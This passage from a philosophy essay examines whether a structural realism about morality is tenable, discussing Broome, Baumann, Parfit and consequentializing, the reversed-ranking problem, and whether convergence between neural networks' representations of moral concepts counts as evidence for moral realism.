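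Both debates include the same appeal to naturalness. Lewis's distinction between natural properties and arbitrary groupings excludes invented relations such as D-distance, and is also supposed to make obligation a better candidate than obligation\*. It can't solve the permutation problem, because every way of filling the places uses the same six hues, or the same two moral properties, right and wrong.

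Psillos's objection to the naturalness reply applies in ethics too, because someone who knows only the role of "right" can't tell whether the property that fills it is natural enough to be a reference magnet.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with Jackson and Pettit's argument from supervenience. They match rightness with a possibly infinite list of situations joined by "or", which looks like the kind of arbitrary grouping that Lewis contrasted with natural properties. A moral functionalist could answer that the same property may have a much simpler description, such as "produces the most happiness" if utilitarianism is true. But that would be a claim about what rightness is, which the structure of common morality would not be enough to establish.

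## What a structural realism about morality would claim

A structural realist about morality would accept what our best moral thinking implies about how moral properties are related, and suspend judgment about what those properties are in themselves. Such a realist would use structure to decide how much to believe about moral facts, whereas moral functionalists use the structure of common morality to define moral words. No philosopher appears to have published a defence of this realist position under this name or a similar one. The closest existing work is an argument about beauty and a proposal to believe moral theories' verdicts but not their explanations.

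### An argument about beauty

In *Representing Beauty*, Alexander Rusnak concludes from agreement between neural networks that the form of beautiful images "has a realist basis". He measured the neighbour overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and four other models on photographs that people had rated for aesthetic quality. The overlap was higher for the beautiful photographs than for the ugly or ambiguous ones.

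Rusnak tried to rule out two simpler explanations. One is that the models' training data contained more beautiful pictures than ugly ones, but the beautiful photographs were less typical than the ugly ones of a sample from ImageNet, a standard collection of training pictures. The other is that the beautiful photographs showed fewer kinds of things, which by itself raises the overlap. The difference remained when he added artworks rated by Chinese viewers and allowed only one picture for each kind of object.

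However, photographs that people rate highly tend to be in focus and have one clear subject. These qualities could make them easier for any vision model to process, so the models might agree about them without detecting beauty. Rusnak also points out that people choose which pictures to take and share partly for their beauty, so human taste affects the training data. He calls the structure of beauty objective but "human-mediated".

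A moral version of this experiment would test whether models agree more about good acts than about bad ones. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because people judge good things to be more alike than bad things, and models could learn that from text.

### The epistemic version

On the epistemic version, we can know how moral properties are related but not what they are. It might include these two claims:

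- Cruelty is worse than rudeness.
- If one act is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.

A utilitarian can accept both claims and add that being worse means producing less happiness, while a non-naturalist can accept both and add that being worse is not a relation science describes. An expressivist can also accept both, taking the first to express stronger disapproval of cruelty than of rudeness and the second to express a commitment to keep one's disapproval consistent.

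So the epistemic version's claim about what we know is not yet realism, and adding its claim about what we don't know doesn't make it realism. Many utilitarians would reject the second claim because they think we can find out what being worse consists in, and expressivists would reject it because they think there is no hidden nature to find.

To be a form of realism, the epistemic version must also claim that moral relations hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. Even this claim is hard to state in a way that excludes expressivists. Many of them would say that cruelty would be worse than rudeness even if everyone enjoyed it, because they disapprove of cruelty in that situation too. They can also call moral claims true, if calling a claim true only repeats it. They can reinterpret words such as "fact" and "represent" in the same way, a problem James Dreier called "creeping minimalism".

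The realist's claim therefore has to be about explanation. For example, a realist could say that we are right to judge cruelty worse than rudeness *because* a relation independent of our attitudes holds between them. Expressivists would reject this, at least if the "because" is not just another moral judgment. Naturalists and non-naturalists could both accept it and still disagree about what the relation is.

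The realist still needs a reason to believe there is such a relation. Worrall's reason was the no-miracles argument, but Stemeroff points out that this argument requires showing that a theory's structure is at least partly responsible for its success. It is unclear what would count as success in ethics. A moral code can help people settle conflicts, but so can a rule about which side of the road to drive on, and nobody thinks that rule works because it matches an earlier fact about which side is correct.

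### The ontic version and the reversed ranking

On the ontic version, moral relations are basic, and a single thing is good or bad only because of how it compares with other things. The nearest model is John Broome's thesis, in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993), that facts about goodness reduce to facts about which things are better than others. His subtitle, *the evil of death is the value of life*, suggests an example. An early death is bad for someone in that it is worse for them than living on.

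Broome thinks that utility theory, which economists use to represent rankings with numbers, can help us analyse the structure of betterness. Suppose a treatment might cure all the patients in a ward, half of them or none, and we give these outcomes the values 10, 7 and 0. If only their order matters, 3, 2 and 1 would do just as well. If the relative sizes of the gaps matter too, we can still change the scale by the rule

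*u*\* = *au* + *b*, where *a* is greater than 0

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −8, the values become 2, −1 and −8. Curing half the patients now has a negative value, but all the comparisons stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from the scale whether that outcome is good or bad until we choose something to compare it with, which fits Broome's thesis.

Broome's view is less radical than most ontic structural realism because it still allows for outcomes that stand in the betterness relation, much as Esfeld and Lam allow for objects. Betterness could also be basic within ethics without being a fundamental part of the world. Ramidi and Scharp note that naturalists tend to treat everything moral as derived from something else. Other philosophers reverse Broome's order. *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (Tucker 2017) follows Moore in taking intrinsic goodness to be the fundamental concept in the theory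 of value.

A problem for the ontic version is that a finite ranking without ties has the same form whether we read it upwards or downwards. We can call the three outcomes All, Half and None, from best to worst. If we pair All with None and Half with itself, one outcome is better than another exactly when its partner is worse than the other's partner. So "better than" and "worse than" are isomorphic. The same works for any such ranking of *n* items if we pair the item in position *i* with the one in position *n* + 1 − *i*. Someone who knew only the form of the ranking therefore couldn't tell which end was best.

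The sizes of the gaps do not solve this. In the example, All is 3 above Half and Half is 7 above None. If we multiply the values by −1, they become −10, −7 and 0, and the gaps are still 3 and 7. We can therefore tell which end is closer to the middle, but not whether that end is the best or the worst outcome. Utility theorists exclude the reversed scale by requiring *a* to be positive, but this only records their convention that higher numbers mean better outcomes.

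Some rankings are lopsided even without numbers. Suppose one outcome is better than two others, and neither of those two is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. Reversing this ranking changes its shape, because it then has two outcomes at the top instead of one. But someone who knew only that one end had a single outcome would need other information to know that this was the good end.

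An ontic structural realist could solve the permutation problem as moral functionalists do, by adding claims about particular outcomes and about behaviour. If the structure includes the claim that curing patients is better than leaving them ill, we can no longer invert the ranking. The result is what Chakravartty calls a concrete structure, with particular things in particular relations. But the added claim is an ordinary moral judgment, and the form of the ranking provides no evidence for it.

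### The historical version

The historical version is closest to Worrall's own argument. On this version, the structure survives when people replace one moral theory with another, and its survival is a reason to believe in the structure.

Some moral changes can be described as keeping a relation between persons while extending it to more people. Athenians stopped enslaving fellow citizens for debt but continued to enslave foreigners, and abolitionists much later demanded the same protection for everyone. But defenders of slavery also believed that a master's interests mattered more than a slave's, which is a claim about a relation, and abolitionists rejected it. Some of the worst mistakes in ethics were therefore about the relations themselves, whereas in Worrall's example physicists kept the relations and gave up a claim about what light is.

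Moral theories also do not usually replace one another as theories of light did. Philosophers still defend three old traditions: consequentialism, Kantianism (which gives special weight to autonomy) and contractualism (which asks what people could reasonably reject). Rival theories need not share a structure either. Some only rank the options, for example, while others also specify how much better one is than another. In *Vive la Différence*, Tarsney considers how to decide what to do when one is unsure which of several structurally different theories is right. A structural realist might want to keep only the structure that all the theories share. Tarsney considers a similar approach, which he calls structural depletion, and finds that it has notable drawbacks, as do the alternatives.

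### The same verdicts with different explanations

Marius Baumann (2025) argues that moral theories can agree about which acts are right while giving incompatible explanations of why they are right, a pattern that is nearly the reverse of Worrall's.

He draws on two projects in ethics. Derek Parfit argued in 2011 that the best versions of the three traditions agree. According to Parfit, the principles that everyone could rationally will are also the ones that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and the ones that nobody could reasonably reject. The other project, called consequentializing, is a method for turning any plausible theory into a consequentialist one with the same verdicts:

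1. Identify what the original theory treats as morally relevant.
2. Describe it as a difference in the value of an act's consequences.
3. Choose the values so that the best outcome always comes from the act that the original theory requires.

Suppose a theory forbids killing one person to save fewer than twelve others, but requires it if twelve or more would be saved. A consequentialist can count each death as −1 and add −10.5 if the agent does the killing. Killing one person to save *n* others then has a value of −11.5, and refusing has a value of −*n*. Killing has the better outcome exactly when *n* is twelve or more, so the two theories always agree about what to do. But the first might explain the ban by the victim's right not to be killed, while the second explains it by the badness of outcomes in which the agent has killed somebody.

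Franz Dietrich and Christian List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content, which is a theory's set of verdicts about what is right, wrong or permitted. They compare it to incompatible scientific theories fitting the same evidence, with verdicts corresponding to observations. Fresnel and Maxwell agreed about the equations that explained the observations, as well as the observations themselves. The two theories of killing agree about the verdicts but disagree about the explanation, which is where a structural realist would look for something in common.

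A defender of the historical version could reply that the theories do share the condition *n* > 11.5, although they reach it from different starting points, much as Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories both yield Fresnel's equations. But the condition only summarises the verdicts, and someone who believed neither explanation could accept it, whereas Worrall needed the shared structure to be more than a summary of observations.

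Parfit's project gives the defender a better example, because he argued that the traditions agree on principles as well as verdicts. A principle against deception can explain why a particular lie is wrong, whether the principle holds because everyone could rationally will it or because accepting it makes things go best. The principle would then correspond to Fresnel's equations, and the dispute over its basis to the dispute over the ether. However, Parfit set out to improve the traditions and compared the versions he considered best. If he preferred some versions because they agreed with the others, their agreement would be weak evidence of anything. The survival of structure is likewise weak evidence for structural realism if philosophers call something structural because it survived.

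### Constructive deonticism

Parfit thought this agreement was good news for moral realists, because opponents of realism often appeal to moral disagreement. Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, argues that it creates a new problem for them. He adapts an argument against scientific realism, which in its moral form runs roughly as follows:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts.
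2. Some of these rivals are as believable as the originals.
3. When two incompatible theories are equally believable, we should withhold belief from both.
4. So we should withhold belief from even our best moral theories.

Baumann does not try to prove the first premise, which depends on whether Parfit or the consequentializers are right. One could also reject the second. In the example, the figure of −10.5 was chosen only to reproduce the other theory's verdicts, which might make the consequentialist explanation less believable. Baumann would answer that simplicity and similar virtues can make a theory more useful without making it more likely to be true. He finds this more plausible in ethics than in science.

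The argument does not affect the verdicts, so Baumann, in *A New Position in Metaethics*, outlines a view he calls constructive deonticism, modelled on van Fraassen's constructive empiricism about science. Van Fraassen believes only what a scientific theory implies about observable things. Similarly, a constructive deonticist believes only a moral theory's verdicts about what to do, and can use whichever theory suits the purpose. Baumann imagines a human rights lawyer who wants the law to protect some further human need. The lawyer should believe that the need deserves protection, but can be agnostic about whether human rights exist.

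Constructive deonticism treats moral claims as attempts to state facts, unlike expressivism, and allows us to know that some acts are right, unlike an ordinary error theory. It would count as realism by the usual definition in metaethics, since it accepts that there are moral truths we can know. But van Fraassen counts as an antirealist about science for taking the same attitude. Baumann thinks most moral realists would regard constructive deonticism as "a second-class realism for disillusioned metaethicists". He would prefer to change the definition so that a realist must also believe some moral explanations.

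Baumann endorses the view only tentatively. He worries that verdicts and explanations may not be clearly distinct. According to Derek Baker, we explain why lying is wrong by bringing it under a more general rule, such as that it is wrong to treat people as mere means. But that rule looks like a more general verdict. Baumann also worries that scepticism about the theories might extend to the verdicts. If we should not believe the theories, it is unclear why their agreement should make us more confident of the verdicts. This second worry is less serious if we can judge particular cases without relying on any of the theories.

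Baker's point affects structural realism too. A structural realist about morality would have to believe more than a constructive deonticist and less than a full realist. Shared principles seem to be the best candidates for the extra thing to believe, but if they are only general verdicts, a constructive deonticist can believe them as well.

### From the geometry of models to moral structure

Convergence between neural networks might seem to provide the evidence that the history of ethics does not. The argument would run:

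1. Separately trained language models arrange moral concepts in similar ways.
2. The best explanation is that their shared arrangement matches a structure outside the models.
3. That structure belongs to morality itself, and not just to the way people talk about it.
4. So morality has, at least approximately, the structure that the models share.

A realist would add that this structure does not depend on what anyone thinks.

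Some evidence supports the first premise. Reblitz-Richardson found that the angles between moral directions were comparable in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. But all of these models came from one laboratory, and no one has yet directly compared two models' moral concepts. If these concepts are like other things that models represent, models probably match more closely in which concepts are neighbours than in the distances between them, as Gröger and colleagues found for pictures and captions.

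The second premise competes with explanations based on what models are trained to do. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that language and vision models develop similar representations because they face overlapping demands. Both need to represent the same broad causal structure to perform well. This is a pragmatist explanation, on which an internal model of the world is more a guide to action than a copy of nature. The world still shapes the representations, since a guide that left out causes would be useless. In the moral case, however, a language model's first task is to predict text, which requires representing what people are likely to write about cruelty, whether or not they are right.

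The third premise is the weakest. Models could agree about morality because they have all learned the structure of human moral talk. Models trained on astrology books would probably agree too, all placing Aries near Leo and Sagittarius, because astrologers class the three as fire signs. Their agreement would be good evidence about astrology books, but it would not be evidence that the signs influence anyone's character.

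We can put this in terms of probability. If moral facts affect the models only through what people have written, then

P(models agree | writing, moral facts) = P(models agree | writing)

Once we know what people have written, learning that the models agree tells us nothing more about the moral facts.

Some of the models' behaviour fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues cite research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. They also cite evidence of "moral hypocrisy", in which models' judgments about concrete cases don't match the abstract principles they endorse. We would expect both from a system that has learned how different people argue. But both findings concern what models write, and the models' internal representations could still share a stable geometry.

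A realist can reply that talk sometimes carries information about its subject. Language models learned roughly where cities are from text alone, because people who write about cities usually know where they are. If people condemn cruelty partly because it really is wrong, then models that learn from their writing have learned about its wrongness indirectly. This is a fair reply, but the case for realism then rests on the claim that wrongness influences what people write, which is what Harman and Sturgeon disagreed about. We can also check what the models learned about cities against a map, whereas we have no way to measure wrongness that doesn't depend on somebody's moral judgment.

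### What realism would have to add

Even if the argument succeeded, it would establish only a shared moral structure, and most moral realists want more than that.

Moral realists usually want moral facts to be mind-independent. Diamond prices also have a structure that a model could learn accurately, but that structure depends entirely on what people are willing to pay. A realist has to say that the moral structure would stay the same if people's attitudes changed. This might still count as a structural claim in Ladyman and Ross's sense, because they count what would happen under other conditions as part of the world's structure. But models trained on people's actual attitudes do not show what would stay the same if those attitudes were different.

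Realists also need an account of reference, which explains what makes a moral word or representation about one thing and not another. As Landau and Keren argue, similar internal structures are not enough to determine this. One option is Cornell realism. Brogaard and Slote, who criticise the view, summarise it in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) as three claims: moral properties are natural kinds, they are identical to or depend on functional properties that we can describe without moral words, and these functional properties causally regulate how people use moral terms. Ramidi and Scharp's account of reference is similar in one respect, since they think a representation is about the things that helped to produce it in the right way.

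A causal account would connect the geometry to the world, but it would also undermine the structural realist's neutrality about what moral properties are. On this account, moral properties regulate our use of words by causing things, and many non-naturalists deny that moral properties cause anything. So securing reference this way would turn a structural realism about morality into a kind of naturalism.

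Finally, realists want moral facts to have authority over action. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that no moral fact can have it. The choice facing his visitor to Moral Twin Earth arises for any sense of "ought", because there is always an alternative, "ought-twin", that requires different actions. We can't settle the choice by saying that we ought to do what we ought to do, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

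One reply is that knowing what we ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If "settling" is a factual relation, it also has a twin, and the question arises again. If it is a commitment, the answer to the question is not another fact. He concludes that only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they treat "what ought I to do?" as the question of what to do. He also doubts that we need moral knowledge to decide how to act. Knowing that a child is drowning and that we can help may be enough to decide whether to save the child.

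Clarke-Doane's argument applies to every moral realist, so it doesn't count against the structural version in particular. But the reversed ranking gives structural realists a simple version of the same problem. One community could pursue whatever is better and another whatever is worse, and the relation guiding each would have the same form. Realists who believe that goodness has a nature can at least claim that its nature makes it worth pursuing, whether or not Clarke-Doane would accept that. Structural realists can't, because they have agreed to say nothing about its nature.

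With all these additions, the view would be structural only in Chakravartty's broad sense. It would make claims about particular relations, namely what causes people to judge as they do and how those judgments should guide action. This need not count against it, since Worrall's structural realism also had to go beyond pure form to answer Newman's objection. But it does mean that the geometry would contribute little to the view.

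### The case for a modest version

A defender could give up the argument from geometry and start from how people reason. Most people are much more certain that cruelty is worse than rudeness than they are of any theory about what badness is. Philosophers have disagreed about what badness is for centuries without having to give up the comparison, so it seems sensible to believe the comparison more firmly than any of the theories. This modest version of moral structural realism would say that many such relations hold independently of our attitudes and that we do not know what grounds them.

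Structural realism about morality could also explain moral progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate about realism is partly over whether progress makes sense without authoritative standards that we might come to know. On the modest version, people make progress when they correct their comparisons, as they did when they stopped ranking a master's interests above a slave's, and they can do this without first discovering the nature of goodness. Constructive deonticists can also say that people corrected their verdicts, but they cannot claim to know why the new verdicts are better. A structural realist could claim to know part of the reason, for instance that a slave's suffering counts as much as a master's, while leaving open what makes suffering count at all.

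The weakness of this defence is its assumption that the relations are independent of our attitudes. Being certain of a comparison does not show that they are, since an expressivist can be just as certain. Agreement across cultures would be better evidence. If models trained on texts from moral traditions that had little contact all ranked betraying a friend as worse than breaking a promise to a stranger, the customs of one society could not explain the agreement.

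Shared human needs could explain the agreement, since people everywhere depend on friends. A naturalist who identifies moral properties with whatever meets human needs would count this explanation as confirmation, because on that view the needs are part of the moral facts. A non-naturalist would count it as a rival explanation, because it accounts for the agreement without non-natural facts. The structural realist would therefore have to take a side on the nature of moral properties to know whether the agreement was evidence of moral truth.
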